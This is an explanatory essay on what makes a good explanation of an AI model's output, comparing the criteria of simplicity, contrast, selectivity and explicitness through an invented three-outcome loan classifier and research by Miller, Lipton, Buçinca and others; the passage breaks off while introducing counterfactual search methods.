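# What makes a good explanation of an AI output: simplicity, contrast, selectivity and explicitness

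## What the four criteria are and where they come from

An explanation of an AI output is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why a model gave that output for a particular input. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may want such an account, and so may the loan officer who has to defend the refusal or the engineer who suspects a fault. Explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to supply these accounts, has produced many techniques but much less agreement on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Researchers have proposed many criteria, including that an explanation should be short (simplicity), show why the model gave this output and not another (contrast), pick out the right causes (selectivity), and be understandable from what is on the page (explicitness).

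Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms humans can understand. This covers both global explanations, which describe a whole model, and local ones, which concern a single output. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an XAI method at twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that most of the methods gave local explanations. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation more narrowly, as the answer to a why-question. On that view, the same output can need different explanations, depending on who asks and what puzzles them.

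### A loan application as the running example

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of outputs. This section uses an invented bank classifier, simpler than anything a bank would use, with three outputs: decline, refer to a human, and approve. For each application, it computes a raw score for every output, called a logit, and returns the output with the highest one. It takes five features of an application, and each feature adds to or subtracts from each logit. The contributions for one applicant are as follows.

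| Feature | Decline | Refer to a human | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Debt | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Short credit history | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Address | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total (logit)** | **3.8** | **3.0** | **0.3** |
| **Probability** | **68%** | **30%** | **2%** |

A feature absent from the application contributes zero, so the numbers measure departures from a blank form. To convert logits to probabilities, one raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three. The powers here are roughly 44.70, 20.09 and 1.35, which gives probabilities of 68%, 30% and 2%, and the model declines the application.

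The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one output to another. The boundary between decline and refer consists of the applications for which those two logits tie for the highest. A small change to an application near this boundary can switch the output from decline to refer, which sends the application to a human reviewer, while the same change far from the boundary shifts the probabilities a little without changing the output.

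The decline column by itself is a feature attribution, a list of numbers that measure how much each part of the input raised or lowered a score. Sorted by size, the list is debt (1.5), missed payments (1.2), short credit history (0.8), income (0.2) and address (0.1). An applicant who asked why the model declined and received a plain attribution would see this list but not the other two columns, because a plain attribution covers only the score of the output the model gave.

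The attribution is exact here because the model does nothing but add. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a model of the same kind, linear regression, in which the prediction is

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀.

Each feature value xᵢ has a fixed weight θᵢ, and the product θᵢxᵢ is that feature's contribution. People can read such a model, they argue, because the features correspond to things somebody measured, every weight has a sign and a size, and the products add up without interacting. In a deep neural network, features interact across many layers, so their contributions have to be estimated. Some methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Others run the model on altered inputs and fit a simple model to the results.

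Estimates like these are post-hoc explanations, which developers produce by applying an explanation method to a model already trained for accuracy. The alternative is to build a model whose own computation serves as the explanation, as the loan model's does. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer built-in interpretability where it is feasible, but they point out that there is no known way to formulate large language models like this, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried a compromise, a neural network trained to behave like a linear model near each input.

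### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A post-hoc method runs its own computation, separate from the model's, so its explanation may not match what the model did. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the loan officer tells the applicant that her income was too low, when income contributed only 0.2 of the 3.8 points behind the refusal. The explanation is short and clear, and she will probably believe it because banks do refuse people for low income. It is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a different version of the model had learned from skewed records to count certain addresses heavily against applicants, a faithful explanation would name the address. The applicant would find that absurd, but the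 explanation would be an accurate account of a flawed model.

Looking at an explanation does not reveal whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) lay out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation method, and find that a person judging by looks alone reaches the correct conclusion in only one of them. Nauta and colleagues recount a well-known case involving saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that traces outlines without access to the classifier. A viewer who sees an animal's outline highlighted may well conclude that the classifier relied on the animal, even though the map would have looked much the same if it had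 not.

None of the four criteria guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model. The officer's remark about income is simple and explicit but still wrong about the model. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users already expected, and so penalise methods that reflect the model better. Researchers who establish a criterion by asking people which explanation they like may therefore have measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

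### The four definitions

Simplicity is how little an explanation contains. It can be measured by the number of causes, features or rules, or by length. An explanation that names only debt and missed payments has two entries, compared with five in the full decline column.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this output rather than that one?" The output being explained is called the fact, and the alternative the asker compares it with is called the foil. Miller took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton, on whose account a contrastive explanation cites a difference between the two cases. The loan model's refusal has two possible foils. An applicant who expected the money compares the refusal with approval, while one who only hoped that a person would look at her file compares it with referral.

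Selectivity means choosing which true causes are worth mentioning to this person. All five features contributed to the refusal, but hardly anyone would want to hear about the address. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) illustrates this with the advice to eat less beef for the sake of the climate. Most people would accept methane from cattle or deforestation as a reason. The electricity that runs the cattle fences also causes emissions, but nobody mentions it.

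Explicitness is how far a person can understand an explanation immediately, without supplying missing parts. "Debt: 1.5" is not very explicit to someone who has never heard of a logit. She has to work out whether 1.5 is a lot, what it adds to, and whether a higher number is good or bad for her. "Your debt counted against you more than anything else" puts the same fact in a form she can use, although it drops the number.

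Simplicity and selectivity are separate criteria, though they are easy to confuse because leaving causes out also makes an explanation shorter. "Debt and missed payments" and "income and address" are equally simple, with two features each, but one is a far better selection than the other. An excellent selection can also be long. For example, an engineer looking for a fault might rightly want four of the five features.

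The literature often blurs the line between selectivity and simplicity. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes selectivity as including only relevant details, then adds that the explanation should be in some sense minimal, which concerns quantity. *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook that many practitioners use, turns the finding that people select causes into advice to give one to three reasons. Miller separates the two. In his account, the explainer selects causes and the recipient then evaluates the explanation, and a preference for fewer causes is one of the things that affect that evaluation.

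*From Probability to Consilience* (2020) divides simplicity into parsimony, which is how few causes or parameters an explanation uses, and unification, which is how well it ties together many separate observations. The two can vary independently. Parsimony applies more directly to a single loan decision, because there is only one output to explain.

### Where the criteria come from

Programmers were writing systems that explained themselves long before deep learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, traces this work to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with hand-written rules. Those systems explained themselves largely by stating their current goals and strategies. Learned models had no hand-written rules to put into words, and when interest in explanation revived in the 2010s,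 researchers mostly built methods first and judged the results by eye.

Miller's survey, which first circulated in 2017, was a reaction to this. He complained that most work in XAI relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes an explanation good, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. Meanwhile philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had studied for decades how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from these fields and drew out four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know:

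- People ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid, so explanations are contrastive.
- People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and they do it with predictable biases, for instance towards causes that are abnormal.
- Citing probabilities or statistical generalisations satisfies people less than citing causes does.
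- Explanations are social: someone passes on knowledge in an exchange, fitted to what the explainer believes the other person believes.

Contrast and selectivity come from this list, and simplicity comes from a later part of the survey, on how people evaluate the explanations they hear. The social finding is harder to turn into a criterion because it describes an exchange between two parties, rather than a property one can check in a single explanation. Selectivity includes part of it, in the words "to this person".

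Miller also distinguished causal attribution from explanation. Causal attribution is identifying the causes of an event. Explanation includes that, but it also involves choosing among the causes to answer a particular question and communicating the answer to someone. In the loan example, the ranked list with debt at the top is an attribution. By Miller's standard, it provides material for an explanation, but most of the explaining remains to be done.

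Miller's survey covers a subset of the publications, chosen for currency and relevance, so its findings rest on one scholar's reading of a large literature and not on a systematic count. The experiments behind them mostly concern people explaining accidents, illnesses and other people's conduct. It is a hypothesis that the results also apply to the outputs of a classifier. Miller supports it by arguing that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the kind of explanation they get from humans. That seems reasonable for a talking assistant and somewhat less obvious for a credit score.

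Miller also acknowledges that people's preferences among explanations are not a guide to truth. He allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better if the aim is to get the listener to act in some positive way. *Human-friendly Explanations*, which condenses the survey into practical advice, ranks an explanation's fidelity below its selectivity, contrast and social fit in importance for human listeners. It makes a sensible exception to this advice for anyone who is legally required to list every influencing feature or who is debugging the model, because they need a complete causal attribution.

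Explicitness has a different origin. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were designing a neural network and needed criteria to check it against. They chose three, each stated as a question: explicitness, also called intelligibility (are the explanations immediate and understandable?), faithfulness (do the relevance scores indicate true importance?) and stability (how consistent are the explanations for similar inputs?). They devised numerical measures for faithfulness and stability, but assessed explicitness qualitatively, by comparing their network's explanations of handwritten digits with those of older methods.

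### Lists of criteria compared

The four criteria do not come as a set from any single source, and the field has not agreed on another set. In one of the most thorough attempts, Nauta and colleagues combined the conceptual literature into twelve properties, all with names beginning with "co", and grouped them by whether they concern an explanation's content, presentation or user. Dembinsky and colleagues later reviewed 362 publications on evaluation metrics and sorted the metrics under seven headings. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (2025), Krutský, Němeček and colleagues started with seventeen properties, Nauta's twelve extended with lawyers' requirements, and cut them to six that a non-specialist could use to choose a method. The table gives the nearest equivalents to the four criteria, though the match is often loose. A dash means that the list has no separate equivalent.

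| Criterion | Miller | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Krutský and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | fewer causes | – | compactness | parsimony | part of intuitiveness |
| Contrast | contrastive | – | contrastivity | – | part of actionability |
| Selectivity | selected | – | context, in part | – | – |
| Explicitness | – | explicitness | composition and covariate complexity | – | part of intuitiveness |
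| Faithfulness | truth, necessary but not sufficient | faithfulness | correctness | fidelity | faithfulness |
| Stability | – | stability | continuity | continuity | robustness |

Some of the differences go beyond names. Krutský and colleagues treat contrast as part of actionability, the degree to which a person can act on an explanation, for example to obtain a different output next time. That suits a refused applicant who wants to reapply better than an auditor, who may want to know why the model declined an application rather than referring it, without wishing to change anything. Their criterion of intuitiveness covers the size of an explanation, the complexity of its features and the quality of its presentation, so a method could score well by being short while using features that no lay person understands.

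Dembinsky and colleagues also tabulate the criteria that 30 earlier reviews used, with entries for 16 of them. Fourteen of those 16 include faithfulness, under that name or as fidelity or correctness, and nine include some measure of size or complexity. Two include contrast, both using the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues. None lists selectivity or explicitness by name, though a few list clarity or comprehensibility. Much of this pattern is probably due to most of the 30 reviews concentrating on metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants. A program can count features, but judging whether an explanation used the right foil or mentioned the right causes requires knowing what somebody wanted to find out.

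Many of these papers call their criteria "desiderata", which adds to the confusion because Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use the word for the goals that people pursue through explanations, such as trust, fairness, accountability or legal compliance. They collected nearly thirty such goals from more than 100 publications and assigned them to users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In their model, an explanation supplies information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding serves the goal. Simplicity, contrast, selectivity and explicitness are properties of the information, at the start of this chain. Most of the publications they found only asserted that explanations serve these goals, and a minority tested this.

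The lack of a standard for judging explanations is a problem in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed a small volunteer sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. The team also had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 11% as containing a formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve. Its answers matched the team's own in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between them is too wide for such errors to explain.

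Legislation has not supplied the missing definitions either. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act provides a right to explanation for high-risk systems, which Krutský and colleagues say include those used to decide access to loans. They add that lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires XAI methods at all. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reports an analysis that found the Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific metrics. If that analysis is right, a bank that had to explain the refusal in the example could not learn from the Act how many of the five features to name, or whether to compare the refusal with approval or with referral.

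## Contrast: what it is and which alternative the asker has in mind

The right explanation of the refusal depends on whether the bank compares it with approval or with referral to a human. The applicant's debt adds the most to the score for decline, 1.5 points, but it also adds 1.4 points to the score for referral, so it explains very little about why the model declined her rather than referring her. Her missed payments do explain that, because they add 1.2 points to decline and only 0.2 to referral. If she had expected approval, debt would be the main reason, because it counts heavily for decline and against approval.

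Miller gives an everyday example in which someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and is told "Because she was hot". That answer works for someone who expected Elizabeth to leave the door shut. It doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. That person needs to know why she chose the door, perhaps because the air conditioning was broken. Someone who wonders why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened the door needs a different answer.

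### Lipton's difference condition

In 1990 Peter Lipton turned this observation into a rule, which he called the difference condition. To explain why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), one must point to a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history that led to Q not happening.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates the idea with two men: Smith, who contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis on the brain, and Jones, who did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If both men had it, the syphilis is still a cause of Smith's illness, but it doesn't explain why he fell ill and Jones did not. Lipton compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not and looks for what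 only one of them had. Mill used the comparison to discover causes, but an explainer may already know the causes and use it to choose among them.

Lipton developed his account against two rivals. One holds that a contrastive explanation first explains the fact by itself, then points out that the fact ruled out the foil. This cannot work for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not stop Jones from getting ill. It also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. Suppose Johnson won a race at high altitude, where he runs particularly well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either of them, so on the two-step account the altitude should explain both contrasts or neither.

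The other rival account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. For contrastive questions, as Lipton reports the proposal, Lewis wanted a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would not explain why he chose Monash. The difference condition rules this answer out because the Oxford invitation is the corresponding event and it is present. Debt plays much the same part in the loan example when the foil is referral, because it counted toward both outcomes.

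Knowing the foil also makes the explainer's job easier. In an example from Miller, a program labels a picture of an animal as a beetle, and somebody asks why it did not choose spider. The explainer need only answer that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation of the label would also have to mention eyes, wings and stingers, but the asker does not need these to understand what rules out a spider. By naming a foil, the asker also shows which part of the model they do not understand.

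Lipton listed several questions that the difference condition left open, including how to define "corresponding" and what to do when there are many differences between the fact and the foil, some favouring the fact and others the foil. In the loan example, debt, missed payments and a short credit history favour decline, while income favours approval. The bank cannot use the difference condition to decide how many of these to mention.

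### One case with a hypothetical outcome, or two actual cases

Another of Lipton's open questions matters more for AI. The condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones. "The mercury in the thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose" seems a good contrastive explanation, but there is no second thermometer in which the corresponding event is missing. The loan refusal is similar because the model processed the application only once. This applicant was never referred, so there is no actual referral whose history we could compare with that of the refusal.

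Miller later used structural causal models to restate the condition so that it covers both situations. These models consist of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. With the equations, we can set a variable to a new value and calculate what would have followed. The bank's classifier already has this form, with equations that compute logits from features and the output from logits.

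Suppose someone asks why the model declined this application (the fact) rather than referring it (the foil). When the alternative is hypothetical, as here, the explanation is a pair of values for the same variable, or for several variables together. The actual value must be part of a cause of the fact, and the other value must be one that would have been part of a cause of the foil. Here the variable is missed payments, with an actual value of "some" and an alternative value of "none". Without the missed payments, the logits would be 2.6 for decline, 2.8 for referral and 0.6 for approval, so the model would refer the applicant to a human.

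Suppose instead that the applicant's brother also applied and the model referred him, and she asks why it declined her and referred him. Both outputs are now real, so the explainer can compare two sets of recorded values without imagining an alternative outcome. The explanation is again a pair of differing values for the same variable, but each value has to be part of a cause of the output in its own case. If the brother has the same debt, income, credit history and address but has never missed a payment, the difference in missed payments explains the contrast.

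Among contrasts between actual cases, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller's survey reproduces, distinguish those between two objects, such as two people, from those between one object's properties at two times. As an example of the second kind, the applicant might ask why the model declined her in October when it had referred her in March. In an example from Lipton, the answer depends on which kind of contrast is meant. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but the government's failure to store food may explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries, particularly if the drought reached those countries too.

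Miller's version clarifies Lipton's "corresponding event" by treating it as the same variable with a different value. But the explanation then depends on which variables the modeller chose. A bank that recorded debt as a share of income would have a different variable to cite for the same refusal. This dependence seems hard to avoid, but it matters less for a classifier than for a famine, because the classifier's developers have already fixed its input variables.

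The two kinds of question can also be hard to tell apart. The applicant who mentions her brother may suspect unequal treatment, or she may only want to know what would have got her own application approved and mention him because he is the easiest comparison. Lipton thought the second motive was typical. He argued that when we ask about Smith and Jones, we would like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed well, but we can't observe that world, so we use Jones instead. With a classifier, an engineer can make the ideal comparison by changing one entry on the form and running the model again.

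### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Researchers often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing, partly because it is easy to run a model again. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Miller warns that the word "counterfactual" refers to different things in the two literatures. In the study of causation it usually means a hypothetical change to a cause, whereas a foil is a hypothetical change to the outcome.

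The loan model shows why this matters when there are three outputs. Missed payments are the only single entry whose removal changes the output, so the shortest counterfactual explanation is "without the missed payments, the result would have been different". That is true, but the different result is referral, so the explanation would mislead an applicant who wanted to know why the bank had not approved her. If she also cleared her debt, the logits would be 1.1 for decline, 1.4 for referral and 1.2 for approval, and the model would still refer her. Approval has the highest logit only when the penalty for a short credit history is removed too.

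The bank could fix the counterfactual explanation by naming approval as its target, but the two explanations would still not be interchangeable. Debt is the largest single reason the application was declined rather than approved, so an applicant who asks why should hear about it. If she asks what to change, she needs the whole list of changes, because clearing the debt alone would still leave the application declined.

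Now suppose the bank abolishes referral and keeps only decline and approve. The asker doesn't need to specify a foil, because approval is the only alternative, and any change that alters the output must lead to it. Removing debt and missed payments is enough to change the output in this version of the model, because it lowers the decline score to 1.1 and raises the approval score to 1.2. Those two features also make the largest difference between the scores, so a short contrastive explanation and a short counterfactual one would both name them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of explanation are distinct when a model has several classes, but that the distinction blurs when it has two. They also note that algorithms usually take the nearest other class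 as the foil, which may not be the one a person has in mind.

### Whether all explanation is contrastive

Miller's survey treats every why-question as contrastive, which goes further than saying that contrast is useful. Philosophers have argued about this stronger claim for decades. Gijsbers (2018) sets out the positions in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* and traces the case for contrast mainly to Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel around 1980.

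They argued that a plain why-question is ambiguous. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "Because he was hungry" answers the first question but not the second. Since the right answer varies in this way, the plain question doesn't specify what to explain until we know the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind.

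Opponents replied that plain explanation is more basic. On one such view, to explain why P happened rather than Q is to explain why P happened and also why Q did not. Lipton objected with an example. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it does not explain why he went out at all. So the contrastive answer can be easier to give than the plain one, and in that case it cannot contain the plain one. Gijsbers gives the case of a man who repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and, when asked why, replies that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it does not explain why he is stabbing himself.

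Gijsbers thinks defenders of plain explanation can answer the objection by treating "P or Q" as given. The question then becomes why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, given that he saw one of the two plays, and a taste for contemporary drama is enough to answer that. Gijsbers ends by proposing that both sides are right, because contrastive explanations are fragments of a larger plain explanation that would cover everything that made a difference. No one can give the whole of it, so all actual explanations are partial.

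Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, objects to Miller's claim with examples from machine learning. A person with no alternative in mind may still ask why a model gave a certain prediction. Although this question is open, a description of the model fully answers it if the question concerns only the model and the model is simple. The loan classifier is simple enough for this. Someone who has the full table of contributions can work out the answer for either foil, so a separate contrastive explanation adds nothing she couldn't find out herself.

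This seems correct to me, but its scope is narrow. The loan model has only five features, and nobody could take in a comparable table for a large neural network. Räz accepts that people must then rely on approximations or particular scenarios. His example also fits well with Gijsbers's proposal, because a small additive model is the rare case where something close to the whole explanation is short enough to give someone.

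Räz's next example is an applicant who wants to know which input the model used. If a clerk left a digit out of her income, this may be what she needs to find out, and she can ask for it without mentioning a foil. I find this example less convincing. Räz concedes that her question is not a why-question and that he has to stretch his own definition to count it as a request for explanation. A defender of contrast could also say that she wants to know why the model gave this output rather than the one her true income would have produced.

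Räz's remaining argument is about what a foil can hide. If the question is why the model declined this application rather than approving it, the answer will be about the applicant's debt and payments, and will take the model as given. But she might have better grounds for complaint against the model, since the bank could perhaps have used a more transparent one that was equally accurate and would have approved her. Räz observes that learning which model the bank used can prompt another contrastive question, about why it chose this model and not another. So the argument shows that fixing the contrast too early can exclude what most needs explaining, not that some explanations lack a contrast. This matters in practice, especially if the bank picks the foil, because it would presumably rather discuss her debts than its choice of model.

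Others, including Lewis, distinguish plain questions from contrastive ones. Van Bouwel and Weber suggest that people ask plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something has surprised them. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier works in general may well be asking a plain question.

For a designer of explanations, it is enough if people who are surprised by an output usually have an alternative in mind. This is much easier to believe than the claim that everyone who asks for an explanation has one. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey, who found that "Why not…?" was a common question about context-aware applications, which adapt their behaviour to the user's situation.

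### Inferring a foil that nobody stated

The applicant who writes to her bank will probably just ask why it declined her, without saying which alternative she has in mind. According to a famous story, reporters asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporters were asking why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

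Lipton gives two reasons why it helps little to avoid guessing the foil by assuming it is simply that the fact did not happen. First, as Miller reports his argument, explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to giving all the causes of P, which is the long list that contrast was supposed to shorten. Second, the question is vague, because answering it requires saying what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. If a match had not lit, it might have been damp, or nobody might have struck it.

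Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer the foil. They recruited 200 adults in the United States and wrote 15 short vignettes, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one vignette, Frank wants cooler air, there is an air conditioner, and Sally opens the window. One group of 51 read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the asker had meant.

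The other participants did not interpret the question. Instead, they judged the alternatives in one of three ways:

- One group did not yet know the outcome and chose what could happen next.
- Another knew the outcome and chose the alternative closest to it.
- A third also knew the outcome and chose what could have happened instead.

Each of the 15 vignettes had three options, so the researchers compared 45 percentages from each group with the percentages for the chosen foils. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched best, with a correlation of .82, compared with .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation.

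Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that learning the outcome changes which alternatives seem relevant, which could explain the gap between .82 and .58. Before Sally acts, Frank looks like the person who might do something, and opening the window looks ineffective. Once she has opened it, the reader infers that she too was hot, or wanted to do Frank a favour, and the obvious alternative is turning on the air conditioner. Miller's survey instead describes the foil roughly as whatever the asker had predicted beforehand, which would make the gap unexpected.

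The three judgements overlapped a good deal, and prior expectation correlated at .86 with what people thought could have happened instead, so it is hard to say how much each contributes separately. But hindsight was also by far the best predictor in a second analysis, which used individual choices rather than percentages. Prior expectation predicted those choices worse than a baseline that treated the three options as equally likely.

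Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, with 50 samples for every question. For each vignette, they checked whether a model's most frequent foil was also the most frequent human choice. Llama-3.1-70B matched in 12 of the 15 vignettes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5. Guessing at random among three options would match in 5 on average. With only 15 vignettes, the difference between 10 and 12 is weak evidence that Llama-3.1-70B matches people better than GPT-5.2 does.

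For three of the four models, the percentages showed some association between the foils a model chose and its judgements about what could have happened instead. When the researchers analysed individual choices, however, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than the equal-likelihood baseline. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that a model's choices can resemble human ones without being reliably linked to its own stated expectations. They suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

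The results from these vignettes may not carry over to the outputs of a classifier. The participants read about people's actions and chose from foils that somebody else had written. They also had no tone of voice to guide them, and in speech a stress on "Adam" or "apple" often shows which foil the asker has in mind. If the main result does carry over, the bank should consider which outcomes would seem possible to the applicant now that she knows of the refusal, rather than what she hoped for when she applied.

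With only two foils, the bank could also ask her which she means, or answer for both. This is probably the best solution for a model with so few outputs, but it becomes awkward with dozens of alternatives and unworkable for a system that writes free text.

### Using the user's likely answer as the foil

Buçinca and colleagues built a system that predicts the foil. They were concerned that people who use AI advice to make decisions often don't get better at the task themselves. Most systems give what the researchers call unilateral explanations, which give reasons for the recommendation without addressing what the user was thinking. The researchers instead trained a simple model on laypeople's unaided choices to predict the answer a person would probably give, and used that answer as the foil.

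The task was to pick the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for instance, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. The one-sided explanation covers the intensity of pilates, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out the indoor setting because that doesn't distinguish the two exercises.

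The system found the differences by scoring both exercises on each aspect of the task, using weights learned from a kinesiology expert, and subtracting one set of scores from the other. GPT-4 then turned the result into prose.

The researchers kept data from 628 participants. Each did five tasks alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by accuracy on the last five tasks, adjusted for accuracy on the first five. The table also gives the share of wrong recommendations that participants followed, which the researchers call overreliance.

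| Condition | Later unaided accuracy | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, after the participant's own decision | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | – |

People who saw explanations with a predicted foil later did significantly better than those who saw one-sided explanations (0.47 versus 0.39). While the AI was helping, the two groups' accuracy was too close to tell apart, at 0.56 with predicted foils and 0.58 with one-sided explanations. People who saw one-sided explanations did not learn significantly more than people who had no AI.

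There is weak evidence that most of the benefit came from choosing a good foil rather than from the contrastive format. The random-foil explanations had the same format as the predicted-foil ones and differed only in the alternative they discussed. Participants who saw them scored 0.41, only 0.02 above the one-sided condition, but the advantage of predicted over random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen exercise usually suited the fictional person in some respect, which made their random foils rather good ones. In medicine, a random treatment would often be an absurd comparison.

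In the after-decision condition, participants gave their own answer first and the system used it as the foil. They scored 0.43, which was not significantly different from the scores with predicted foils or one-sided explanations. Part of the reason may be that participants who already agreed with the AI gave the system no foil, so it showed them a one-sided explanation. Participants in the after-decision condition also felt less competent and less autonomous than those who saw a predicted foil, perhaps because the system kept explaining why their answer was worse. These results count a little against my suggestion that a bank should simply ask for the foil, although committing to an answer is more demanding than saying which outcome one had expected.

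None of the contrastive conditions reduced overreliance much. The researchers set the AI to be right about 71% of the time, and participants followed more than half of its wrong recommendations whichever explanation they saw. The study's design may be partly responsible. When the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was an even less suitable exercise, so the comparison made a poor recommendation look good. The researchers did not test what happens when the foil is the correct answer. A real system can't detect when this is the case, and its explanation would then support a wrong recommendation over the user's correct answer.

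The learning gain was in knowledge about exercise. The researchers simulated the AI and controlled its errors, and they did not measure whether participants understood how it had reached its recommendations. The result therefore supports using contrast to teach people a task, but it is only indirect evidence that contrast helps them understand a model. The participants were crowdworkers doing a single kind of task. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking gained more from predicted foils than those who scored low (0.52 against 0.42). The final test came straight after the assisted tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

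## Finding the smallest change of input that changes the output

Once an explainer knows the foil, the most direct way to give a contrastive explanation is to change the input until the model returns the foil, then report the change. An engineer can do this exhaustively for the loan classifier, because if each of the five entries is either on the form or blank, there are only 32 possible forms. Checking them all confirms that blanking missed payments is the smallest change needed for referral, and that approval requires no fewer than three blanks, which can be missed payments, debt and short history.

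Nobody can try every input to a model with hundreds of features, or with features that take any value in a range. Researchers instead use several methods to search for the decision boundary, which differ in how they search and in what counts as a small change.

### Getting close to the wanted output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into an ordinary optimisation problem. They wanted to tell people something useful about an automated decision without having to describe the model's inner workings. For instance, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that the bank would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000.

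Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, f(x′) the model's score for it and y′ the score somebody wants. The method looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

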